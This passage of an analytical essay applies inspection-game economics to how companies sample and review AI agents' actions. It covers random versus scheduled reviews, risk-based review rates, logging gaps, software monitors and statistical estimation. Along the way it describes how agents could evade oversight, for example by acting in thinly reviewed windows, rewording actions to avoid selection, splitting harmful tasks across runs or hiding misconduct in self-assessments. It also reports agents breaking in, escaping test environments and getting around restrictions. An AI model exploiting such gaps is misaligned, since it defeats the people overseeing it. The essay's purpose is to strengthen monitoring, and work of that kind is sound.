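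This problem exists only because the inspectee can see when the inspector has run out of visits. If the visits were secret, a coin toss would give a 50% chance of detection on each day, which is ample. Another solution is to decide each day's review by a separate random draw, so that past reviews don't help predict future ones. The number of reviews then varies somewhat from week to week.

*Recursive inspection games*, by the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel, extends the analysis to many periods and repeated violations with different rewards. One example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the theft that completes a bomb may be worth the most. The inspector discovers a theft only by inspecting while it happens, so they never know how many have already succeeded. Under reasonable assumptions about the payoffs, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on that number.

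The best strategies are random, but the inspector can still gain by announcing how likely a visit is on any day, without revealing when one will happen. According to von Stengel, an inspector who commits to such a strategy can induce legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this commitment "leadership".

### The detection probability that deters

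Rearranging the earlier formula for an offender's expected value, (1 − p)G − pF, shows that an offence stops being worthwhile when

p ≥ G / (G + F)

For the trader in the earlier example, with a penalty of 2,000, the threshold is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%, at the close and 40/2,040, or about 2.0%, at night. The 5% detection rate at the close was therefore just enough to deter the trader, but the 1% rate at night was about half the threshold.

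The review rate should therefore be higher at the close than at night. Suppose there are 10,000 trades in each period and reviewers always recognise an offence when they examine it. About 476 reviews at the close and 196 at night, or 672 in total, would deter the trader at both times. If reviewers split the same 672 evenly, they would examine 3.4% of trades in each period. That is more than they need at night, but the trader would still expect to gain about 29 from manipulation at the close. Deterring the trader at both times with equal rates would take 952 reviews, or 42% more.

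Reviewers must still choose trades at random within each period. If they always examined the first 476 trades at the close, the average rate would be right, but a manipulator could avoid review by trading after those 476.

The threshold also depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty F | Threshold at the close (gain of 100) | Threshold at night (gain of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
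| 500 | 16.7% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 28.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With no penalty, the incentive disappears only if detection is certain and also takes away the gain. Some AI agents may belong in the bottom row, since it is unclear whether the prospect of a penalty affects them. The thresholds are probabilities of detection, so reviewers who recognise only half of the offences they examine need to review twice as often to reach them.

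### When the budget is too small

If reviewers can manage only 400 reviews, they cannot deter the trader at both times. The figures below show what happens when they divide the 400 in different ways.

| Reviews at the close / at night | Value of acting at the close | Value of acting at night | Choice of a trader with one act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 200 | 58 | −0.8 | Close |
| 342 / 58 | 28 | 28 | Either |
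| 400 / 0 | 16 | 40 | Night |

Splitting the reviews 342 to 58 holds the trader's expected gain to 28, the lowest possible. But reviewers presumably care more about the damage than about the trader's profit. If manipulation does more damage at the close, they should move a few more reviews there. The trader will then still manipulate the market, but will prefer to do it at night, when it does less harm.

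If a trader can act at both times, reviewers can deter misconduct at night with 196 reviews, but even all 400 would not deter it at the close. They should therefore use 196 reviews at night and the other 204 to catch what they can at the close. With 500 reviews, they could deter misconduct at either time but not both, and would have to decide which offence is worse.

### Announcing where enforcement will fall

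When enforcement is very thin, spreading it evenly may deter nobody. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half will commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of escaping a check, so all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If the police announce that they will check all 50 brown-eyed citizens and none of the blue-eyed ones, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes do.

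The same result holds at the lower detection rates needed to deter a trader. Suppose 100 traders can each gain 100 from manipulation, and reviewers can detect an average of 2% of offences. Spreading reviews evenly would deter none of the traders, and about 98 offences would go undetected. If reviewers instead announced a detection rate of 4.8% for 42 traders and no review for the rest, they would deter those 42 and leave 58 offences undetected.

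The police should concentrate their checks if each extra check deters more people than the one before, and spread them evenly if each deters fewer. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two levels of enforcement. On a graph of crime against enforcement, dividing people into two groups puts average crime on a straight line between two points of the curve, and adding a third group cannot bring it below the lowest such line.

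Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, reaches a similar conclusion about exams. Schools should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what the test will cover, while a vaguer standard works better for more able students. Lazear compares telling students what the test will cover to announcing where the police are when detection is expensive.

Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announce the motorway section and six-hour period for a speed check, but not the direction of traffic or the radar's exact position. They usually hide the radar, which runs for about three hours on average. Drivers therefore know where the risk is higher, but not exactly where or when to slow down. Using records of 6.5 million vehicles, Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement would be close to its cost.

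All of this assumes that people cannot easily move from the watched group to the unwatched one. Citizens can't change their eye colour, and a driver who takes a slower road to avoid a speed check loses the time that speeding would have saved. But offenders can often change when they act. If reviewers announced that they would watch the close and ignore the night, a trader who could break the rules at either time would wait for the night.

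Concentration also works less well when detection itself prevents harm, as when police seize an illegal gun. An earlier version of the paper, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (2005), gives an example in which the benefit of crime varies evenly across the population, from zero to the size of the penalty. If the police check half of 100 people at random, 50 offend and 25 of them escape detection. If the police announce that they will check one half and ignore the other, 50 people still offend, but all of them escape detection.

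The same version suggests that airports announce heavy screening for a flight shortly before boarding, when an attacker can no longer switch flights without arousing suspicion. Screening also has an advantage against teams, because catching one member stops the attack. The threshold for deterring a single attacker is again G / (G + F). If that threshold is 4.8% and an attack needs all ten members of a team to get through, an independent 0.5% chance of catching each one is enough.

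### Fixed dates and random dates

An audit, unlike a speed check, can uncover what someone did months earlier. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) studies inspections of this kind. An employer hires someone for a long project, and the worker secretly chooses at each moment whether to work or shirk. Working can lead to a breakthrough and shirking to a breakdown, and either one ends the project. If the worker has shirked, an inspection reveals it and the employer fires the worker. The employer wants to prevent shirking at the lowest cost.

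Inspections work best on fixed dates if effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as in a start-up company, and on random dates if effort mainly prevents breakdowns, as with a guard at a nuclear plant. This is because the worker fears an inspection only if the project is likely to last until then, and shirking makes a project last longer if it delays a breakthrough but end sooner if it leads to a breakdown.

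Suppose a project on which the worker never shirks has an 80% chance of still running at an early date, 50% at a middle date and 20% at a late one. The employer pays for an inspection only if the project is still running when it is due. Inspecting at the middle date therefore has the same expected cost as tossing a coin to choose between the early and late dates. The figures below assume that shirking makes the project end twice as fast if it causes breakdowns and half as fast if it delays a breakthrough.

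| Chance that the project is still running | Early date | Middle date | Late date | Coin toss between early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker is honest | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Shirking causes breakdowns | 64% | 25% | 4% | 34% |
| Shirking delays a breakthrough | 89% | 71% | 45% | 67% |

If shirking causes breakdowns, the coin toss catches 34% of shirkers and the fixed date catches 25%, for the same money. A shirker expects the project to collapse soon, so they have little to fear from a late inspection, but an early one is a serious threat. An uncertain date is therefore worse for the shirker than a fixed date in the middle. If shirking instead delays a breakthrough, it keeps the project going, so the shirker will probably still be there for a later inspection. The fixed date then catches slightly more shirkers, 71% compared with 67%.

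Tossing a coin to choose between two known dates would fail, because a worker who got past the early date would know the next inspection was a long way off. Ball and Knoepfle instead keep the chance of an inspection constant, however long ago the last one took place. If shirking does not affect the length of the project, fixed and random dates work equally well.

Fixed inspection dates are more attractive when inspections can miss shirking. If evidence builds up slowly, a second inspection soon after the first will probably find nothing new, so it makes sense to space them out. When shirking mainly causes breakdowns and inspections are accurate enough, the best schedule starts with a period without inspections. When that period ends, the employer either inspects immediately or waits and inspects at a random time.

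Random inspections regain their advantage if the worker can remove the evidence. In the simplest case, where shirking does not affect the length of the project, random inspections are best if evidence disappears at least as fast during honest work as it builds up during shirking. Restaurants that clean up just before an inspector arrives are a similar case. Ball and Knoepfle's results also depend on the worker wanting to keep the job, because dismissal is the only punishment in their model.

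### Quiet periods after an inspection

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm both to learn about its quality and to motivate effort. The firm earns more when it has a better reputation, and each inspection makes its current quality public. Effort improves quality, but the improvement gradually fades, so the firm has an incentive to make an effort only if it expects an inspection soon enough.

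Suppose the value of today's effort falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year, and effort is worthwhile only if the firm expects at least 80% of that value to remain at the next inspection. With fixed dates, the regulator has to inspect every 81 days, or about 4.5 times a year. With random inspections at a constant rate, an average of four a year is enough. Fixed dates require more inspections because the firm has much more incentive than it needs just before each one.

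A random inspection may come so soon after the last one that the regulator learns almost nothing. Varas and colleagues find that a mix of scheduled and random inspections is best if the regulator values the information enough. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a fixed quiet period. When that period ends, it inspects some firms immediately and the others at random, with a chance of inspection that doesn't depend on how long they have waited. In the example, the quiet period lasts at most 81 days. There is no quiet period if the regulator cares only about incentives, and all inspections have fixed dates if information matters most.

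The quiet period is safe in this model because quality changes slowly. A firm that slacks off just after an inspection is likely to have lower quality at the next one. But a trader who manipulates one closing price and then trades honestly for two months may leave no sign of it at the next review, so an announced quiet period would be a convenient time to manipulate the price.

### Proving that reviews are random

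A regulator that claims to inspect at random can save money by skipping inspections, and firms cannot easily tell whether an inspection was skipped or they were just not selected. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) analyses a regulator that cannot bind itself to a plan. In the model, predictable inspections are best because the firm notices immediately if the regulator misses one. The firm would then stop expecting inspections and stop making an effort, and this prospect gives the regulator a reason to keep to the schedule.

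A regulator that can commit to random inspections achieves the same compliance at lower cost. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one institution plan the inspections and another carry them out, and keeping records that outsiders can verify. Reviewers of computer logs could do this by having software draw cases at random and store the list where the reviewers cannot change it. An auditor could then check whether the reviewers had examined every case on the list. But if the people or agents under review can see the list before they act, they can exploit it as they would a schedule.

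### Preventing rare, severe harm

Of these models, Ball and Knoepfle's breakdown case, in which the aim is to avoid disasters, is closest to the problem of preventing rare, severe harm. It supports random inspections at a constant rate. But it assumes that negligence raises the risk over time, so an inspection may come early enough to end the project before anything goes wrong. If one action can do all the damage at once, only a review before it takes effect can prevent the harm directly. A later review can help only if the prospect of it deters the offender.

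Announced gaps in review are hard to justify for AI agents. Eeckhout and colleagues aim to minimise the number of crimes, so they can accept leaving one group unchecked if enough people elsewhere behave. That is too risky if a single offence in the unchecked group could be catastrophic. Lazear's argument has the same weakness when offenders can move to where nobody is checking. Varas and colleagues allow a quiet period after a review because they assume quality changes slowly, but an agent that has just passed a review can still take a disastrous action a minute later.

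Deterrence alone is also a poor guide to how often reviewers should check dangerous actions, because the threshold G / (G + F) includes the offender's gain but not the victim's loss. Suppose an offender would gain 40 by deleting a company's backups, and the company would lose millions. With a penalty of 2,000, a 2% chance of detection is enough to deter someone who calculates correctly. But if the offender misjudges the odds or doesn't care about the penalty, 98% of such deletions will go undetected. The review rate should therefore rise with the possible harm as well as the gain, even when it is already high enough to deter a calculating offender.

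## Choosing which agent actions to review

Reviewing actions at higher rates when they could do more harm requires extra review capacity. AI companies already have software that reads far more of their agents' work than any team of people could, so what they lack is mainly human attention.

### What companies cover, and how soon

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams, and none triggered the highest level. That is about 46 conversations a week, close to the 50 or so trajectories that researchers at Anthropic read. Many of OpenAI's alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so there were fewer genuine cases.

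The share of agent work that software reviews is harder to establish. One of Anthropic's monitors samples at most a quarter of calls, but roughly half of the text from common agent set-ups reaches it at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This is presumably because each prompt includes the session history. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents, but it did not give a sampling rate.

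For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks assessing how much of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affect its production safeguards, but METR, where Rein works, has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The exercise covered the system as of 21 July, when OpenAI was expanding it, so it does not show how much OpenAI monitors now.

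METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The assessment is weaker than an audit because the companies could redact their own information or withdraw without explanation.

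OpenAI wants to shorten the delay between an action and its review, and may eventually check actions before they take effect. GovAI recommends that companies report the time between an attack and its detection, and how often human reviewers escalate the planted attacks that reach them. OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but GovAI gives this result little weight because employees may notice only the obvious cases. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes a regular public measure of how well it oversees its agents, and says it plans to let outside evaluators track it.

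### Where thin windows arise

Agents can work through nights and weekends, when most reviewers are off duty. If people review actions only as they happen, they will review a smaller share of them at those times.

A burst of activity at any hour also lowers the share of actions that get reviewed. If a team can review 500 actions a day and its agents usually take 10,000, the review rate is 5%. On a day when the agents take 30,000, the rate drops to 1.7% unless the team sets the rest aside to review later.

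Putting work aside can create a backlog. Suppose software raises 120 alerts a day and people can deal with 100. After 30 days, 600 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits six days. Staff may then start closing alerts unread, as they did at the broker with 15 million of them. Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. People had to judge every task that software flagged as faulty, and flags began to arrive faster than they could review them. The company froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Even so, Anthropic found reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

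Outages and wrong settings can remove a check. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting switched off Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology on all traffic from its human feedback platforms. It also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The risk was misuse by the roughly 50,000 people with access, but an agent's log can fail in the same way. Anthropic still had transcripts to search. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that a later automated review flagged 62 of them, not counting deliberate tests, and that the company found no evidence of concerning misuse.

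Two other gaps do not depend on when an agent acts. If reviewers read only the first 100 actions of each run they select, they miss 90% of a 1,000-action run, however many runs they select. If a company labels some kind of work low-risk and stops reviewing it, nobody will find out if the label is wrong. The cybersecurity tests that Anthropic sampled at a rate of 0.2% turned out to be among the riskiest things its models did.

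Reviewers also get tired. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibáñez and Toffel, 2020) studied thousands of food-safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors cited about 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. If reviewers of agents tired at the same rate, someone who recognised 70% of bad actions at the start of the day would recognise about 55% after six hours, even though monitoring density would not change.

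A team that always leaves the previous night's actions until the end of the shift therefore reviews them when it is least attentive. Shuffling the queue is an easy way to prevent this. Ibáñez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance. Planting a few known bad actions in the queue might keep reviewers alert in a similar way, and would show how many they recognise.

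### Sharing 500 reviews between day and night

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 8,000 in the daytime and 2,000 at night, and a company can afford 500 reviews. Most of its reviewers work in the daytime, so it reviews 480 daytime actions (6%) and 20 night ones (1%). An agent takes three bad actions in one of the two periods. If reviewers choose each action independently with probability r and recognise a share s of the bad ones they examine, then

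chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − rs)³

With s at 100%, this is simply the chance of examining at least one of the three.

| Plan | Review rate | Examine at least one of three | Catch at least one if reviewers recognise 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, daytime | 6% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Uneven, night | 1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Even, either period | 5% | 14.3% | 10.1% |

Moving 80 reviews from day to night makes reviewers almost five times as likely to examine a bad action at night, and lowers the daytime chance by less than a sixth. Reviewers will miss some of the bad actions they examine, but this lowers every figure by nearly the same proportion, so it doesn't change which plan is better. It may change whether the plan deters anyone, because a 5% review rate then gives only a 3.5% chance of detection, below the 4.8% needed at the close to deter the trader described earlier.

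The 70% recognition rate is an assumption, and we should not expect the actual rate to stay constant. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which software monitors' accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the same monitor may catch a smaller share of misconduct without noticing the change.

How much the uneven plan costs depends on the concentration ratio. The figures below give the chance that reviewers examine any one bad action.

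| Concentration ratio at night | Share of bad actions at night | Uneven plan | Even plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.3 | 25% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 43% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

The two plans find the same amount of misconduct if it is spread evenly, and the even plan finds more if misconduct is more common at night. The difference is very small at a ratio of 1.3, roughly the size of the gaps in the restaurant studies, but at a ratio of 10 the uneven plan examines only half as much misconduct as the even plan. The uneven plan does better only if misconduct is more common in the daytime, perhaps because agents do their most sensitive work then. In that case, the company should review sensitive work more often at any hour, instead of using the time of day as a rough guide to it.

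### Higher rates for riskier actions

A company can divide the same 500 reviews by what the actions could do:

| Type of action | Actions a day | Review rate | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as reading files or running tests | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Sensitive, such as changing permissions | 800 | 15% | 120 |
| Irreversible, such as deleting backups | 200 | 100% | 200 |

These rates are the same day and night. Compared with the even plan, the company reviews fewer routine actions (2% instead of 5%) so that it can review every action that could do permanent damage.

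The 2% minimum is there because labels can be wrong. An agent might delete data with a command that usually only tidies up temporary files, or split one dangerous action into several that look routine. If reviewers never checked actions labelled routine, they would miss any harm that got past the labels, and an agent that understood the labels could hide harm there. The minimum limits this risk, and it should apply to every period and every type of work, including any that the company considers harmless.

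The label should also come from something the agent can't easily influence. Software can look up which tool the agent called and which files or accounts it touched. If the label instead depends on the agent's description of its actions, a misleading description lowers the review rate.

### Drawing the sample

Reviewing every 20th action also gives a 5% rate and is easier to organise than a random draw. But an agent that detects the pattern can predict which actions will not be reviewed. Even if the agent has not detected the pattern, this method can miss problems in repetitive work. If the agent keeps repeating the same 20 steps, reviewers will only ever see one of them.

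Independent random selection avoids both problems, though it makes the workload less regular. If each of 10,000 daily actions has a 5% chance of review, the number selected will fall between about 457 and 543 on 95% of days. Random selection also leaves long gaps by chance. Any given stretch of 60 actions has about a 5% chance of containing no review, whereas checking every 20th action never leaves more than 19 in a row unreviewed. However, an agent can't plan around the random gaps because it can't predict them.

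A company that needs exactly 500 reviews can wait until the day is over and draw 500 actions at random from the completed log, so the agent can't see anything about the draw while it works. The random numbers should come from a source the agent can't access. Some systems instead select records by running their text through a fixed formula, and an agent that knew the formula could reword an action until the formula no longer selected it.

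Drawing actions from a log also means that the review rate doesn't have to depend on when reviewers work. In the example, the daytime team can draw 100 of the night's 2,000 actions at eight in the morning and read them alongside 400 from the day, so the company reviews both periods at the same rate without hiring a night shift. After a burst of activity, it can keep the rate at 5% and take longer to finish the reviews, or limit how many agents may run until reviewers catch up.

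If reviewers leave overnight actions until morning, an action taken at 11 p.m. waits at least nine hours, and the agent can do a great deal more in that time. OpenAI's current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so a review the next morning might have come in time, but many attacks are faster.

Sampling also has to be routine. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to Anthropic's confidence that automated monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, because break-ins by the company's own models were not found in stored transcripts until events at OpenAI prompted a search. A small weekly random sample might have missed the break-ins, which were very rare. But it might have revealed much sooner that test runs had unintended internet access, because many more runs had that access than misused it.

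### Whole runs or single actions

Suppose the 10,000 actions come from 200 runs of 50 actions each. Reviewers could read 500 single actions chosen at random from across all the runs, or ten whole runs chosen at random, which also contain 500 actions. If all three bad actions are in one run, sampling single actions has a 14.3% chance of including at least one of them, while sampling whole runs has only a 5% chance of including that run.

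But a reviewer who sees a single action may not understand it. Copying a file is harmless in most runs and theft in a few, and the difference may lie 30 steps earlier. If reviewers of whole runs recognise 90% of misconduct, their chance of catching the bad run is 4.5%. Single-action reviewers do worse than that if they recognise less than about 30% of the bad actions they see:

| Recognition of a single bad action | Chance of catching at least one of three |
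|---|---|
| 70% | 10.1% |
| 30% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 3.0% |

Reviewing single actions works better for offences that are obvious in themselves, such as switching off a log, while reviewing whole runs works better for offences that consist of many innocent-looking steps. Reviewers can also select single actions at random and then read as much of the surrounding run as they need. This keeps the wider coverage of sampling single actions and makes offences easier to recognise, but each review takes longer.

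Some misconduct is spread over several runs, so even a complete run may look innocent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. Agents that leave notes for each other could split a harmful task across runs in the same way, so it would help reviewers to see all the runs that used the same notes or account.

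### Approval before irreversible actions

A person or a program has to approve some actions before they take effect, such as deleting a backup or publishing a file.

A short pause could have prevented some recent mistakes at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says the cases it found had minimal impact, but a submitted form cannot be reliably withdrawn. For its high-risk tests, Anthropic has since built a classifier (a program that sorts actions into types) to detect attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it can run, ends the task and alerts a person.

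Human approval works only if people take it seriously, and they may not if agents ask too often. According to figures from Anthropic's research in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still paying attention. They seem to find it more useful to watch and step in than to approve every action.

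The same research found that most agent actions on Anthropic's public service are low-risk and reversible, so approvals can be rare. In the example, reviewing 200 irreversible actions a day at three minutes each would take ten hours. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 500 hours, and reviewers would probably start approving actions without reading them.

Approvals bring back the staffing problem that complete logs solve, because somebody must be awake to approve an action at 3 a.m. The simplest solution is often to let the action wait until morning. A tired person on call may approve it just to go back to sleep, and oversight would again be thin at night.

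Companies can also make fewer actions irreversible. If a deletion only hides the files for 30 days before erasing them, a reviewer who reads the log the next morning can still undo it. Payments can go into a queue that somebody releases once a day. Neither delay helps if the agent has permission to shorten it.

### When part of the log is missing

The local agencies that measured particles in the air could benefit from a broken monitor, because the EPA mostly ignored the missing days. In the US Acid Rain Program, the same agency took the opposite approach. The program requires power plants to measure their sulphur dioxide hour by hour and to hand over one permit for each ton they emit. A plant that loses readings must fill the gap with an estimate, and the estimate gets harsher the longer the gap and the worse the monitor's record:

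| Share of hours with valid readings | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the readings just before and after (up to 24 hours) | That average, or a level exceeded in only 10% of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the readings just before and after (up to 8 hours) | That average, or a level exceeded in only 5% of those hours, whichever is higher |
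| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in those hours | Highest reading in those hours |
| Below 80% | Highest level the plant could produce | Highest level the plant could produce |

A plant with an unreliable monitor has to hand over permits for pollution it probably didn't emit, which gives it good reason to repair the monitor, while an occasional fault costs a careful plant almost nothing.

The equivalent for AI agents is to treat unlogged activity as suspect. If ten minutes are missing from an agent's log, reviewers can assume that the agent might have done the most harmful thing its permissions allowed. They would then check other evidence, such as which files changed or which passwords were used, and the agent would lose its riskier permissions until they had finished. Like plants with unreliable monitors, teams whose logs often have gaps would face more review and tighter limits on their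 agents.

The rule for agents has to be stricter about short gaps. The Acid Rain Program can fill in a missing hour with an average because the harm from sulphur dioxide depends on the total over months, but an agent can do all its damage in one unlogged minute. Most gaps will still have innocent causes, such as a full disk, and if a company suspended every affected agent for a week, its staff would soon work around the rule. A quick check after each gap, with heavier consequences for repeated ones, is more realistic.

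The people running the agents should bear the burden, since they can fix the logging. The prospect of losing permissions is much less certain to influence an agent. Even if the rule has no effect on the agent, it is still useful because it ensures that somebody checks.

### When software can check everything

This sampling might be unnecessary, because a program can read all 10,000 actions, and the computation needed to do so is falling. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority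 ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining conversations.

Monitoring software with a 1% false alarm rate can flag far more harmless actions than bad ones, because bad actions can be much rarer than 1%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that offline monitoring found agents getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include at most one such case. The software would flag it along with about 100 harmless actions, and a reviewer would have to find it among them.

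Software still helps enormously. Suppose it recognises 80% of bad actions, and that people recognise 70% of those they examine. They read all of the roughly 100 flagged actions and use the other 400 reviews for a random 4% of the unflagged ones. The chance of catching a given bad action is then

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.566, or about 57%

With 500 random reviews and no software, it was 3.5%. No refinement of the sampling could produce an improvement of that size.

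Almost all of the 57% depends on people reading the flags. If nobody follows up the flags raised at night, the chance of catching a bad action at night falls to about 0.6%, even though the software has checked every action. That is lower than without the software, because the flagged actions go unread and the random sample is drawn only from the rest. Even with full software coverage, oversight is therefore still thin when few people are following up flags.

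The 400 random reviews add only half a percentage point to the 57%, but they are the only protection against any kind of misconduct that the monitor never flags. They have a 2.8% chance of catching each such action, and they are also the only way to learn that the monitor is missing it. A company could reasonably shift some of the random reviews to reading the flagged cases more carefully, but not all of them.

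Self-assessment may miss misconduct that a model has deliberately concealed, because the model might conceal it in the assessment too. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to detect people who misuse Claude, and in those cases the model has no obvious reason to hide anything. The 78% figure comes from a comparison with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

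Each self-assessment includes a priority score, which lets people read the most worrying cases first. When there are more flags than they can read, those with the lowest scores may never be read. If people also read a random share of the low-priority flags each day, an agent could not rely on a low score to avoid review.

### Costs and privacy

Human review takes a lot of staff time for what it finds. At three minutes each, 500 reviews take 25 hours, or about a working day for four people after breaks and other duties. To have a 95% chance of examining at least one of three bad actions by random selection alone, the company would need to review 63% of all actions, which would take more than 300 hours a day. It makes little sense to pay people for that extra coverage while software is cheaper. Several of the measures above cost almost nothing, though, because they use the staff a company already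 has: spreading the same reviews evenly over day and night, shuffling the queue, and choosing actions at random instead of by number.

Complete logs also create a privacy problem, because they contain other people's information. An agent that answers a customer's email, for example, leaves the email in its log. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of monitoring, some because they used its coding agent on user data that needed more privacy than the monitor could provide. The company also did not monitor the use of its models on classified government networks. The reasons are understandable, but these exemptions remove oversight from some of the most sensitive work.

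Keeping logs longer makes later review possible but increases the damage if somebody steals them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had arranged for it to keep none. Thirty days is ample for a team that reviews each night's work the next morning, but most of the evidence would be gone if an investigation started three months later, as Anthropic's did after the first of its April break-ins.

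Companies can make review less intrusive by having software read everything and showing people only the selected cases, with names and account numbers removed. If that is still too intrusive, the log can record which tools the agent used, and when, without the content. Reviewers would recognise less misconduct from such a record, so agents exempt from content logging should have fewer permissions than others.

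Sampling rates can be made public, because outsiders need them to judge whether coverage is adequate and a random draw still works when its rate is known. There is good reason to withhold instructions for switching off the monitor. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that simple ways to do this exist, but it left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

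## Measuring whether bad actions cluster where review is thin

Under the uneven plan in the example, reviewers read 480 of the 8,000 daytime actions and 20 of the 2,000 night ones. Suppose they find six bad actions from the day and one from the night. The raw count makes misconduct look like a daytime problem, but each find stands for a different number of actions, because the review rate was 6% by day and only 1% at night. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool in survey statistics, corrects for this by weighting each find by one over its review rate:

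estimated bad actions = sum of (1 / review rate) over all finds

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 480 of 8,000 | 20 of 2,000 |
| Finds | 6 | 1 |
| Weight of each find | 16.7 | 100 |
| Estimated bad actions | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated rate | 1.25% | 5% |

The estimated concentration ratio is therefore 4. The method is right on average if the company knows every action's review rate and none of the rates is zero. If reviewers never look at some kind of work, the company can't use weighting to find out what happens there.

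Review rates can also vary by action. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Items with higher risk scores are more likely to be sampled, and a small constant added to every score gives even the safest-looking items a chance of selection. A company could use its monitor's flags in the same way. If reviewers read all 100 flagged actions and 400 of the other 9,900, they would count each bad action found in the flagged group once and each one found in the rest about 25 times.

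Uneven weights make the overall estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, over all reviews. For the 480 daytime and 20 night reviews, the effective sample size is 300, so the company's estimate of its overall misconduct rate is about as precise as one from 300 evenly spread reviews.

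### One find in twenty

The night estimate depends on one find in 20 reviews. Its exact 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, is about 0.1% to 25%. For six finds in 480 reviews, the interval is about 0.5% to 2.7%. The concentration ratio could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 33, so misconduct might be far rarer at night or far more common. Even if the true rate were 1.25% at all hours, 20 night reviews would produce at least one find 22% of the time.

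For one find in 20, the usual error bar of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, but a rate can't be negative. With no finds, the bar has zero width, as if the rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such error bars on simulated data with known true rates. Even with 100 data points, the 95% bars contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval here is 0.9% to 24%, which is still too wide to be much use.

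### How many night reviews are enough

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a standard formula for distinguishing two rates, p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level,

reviews in each period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

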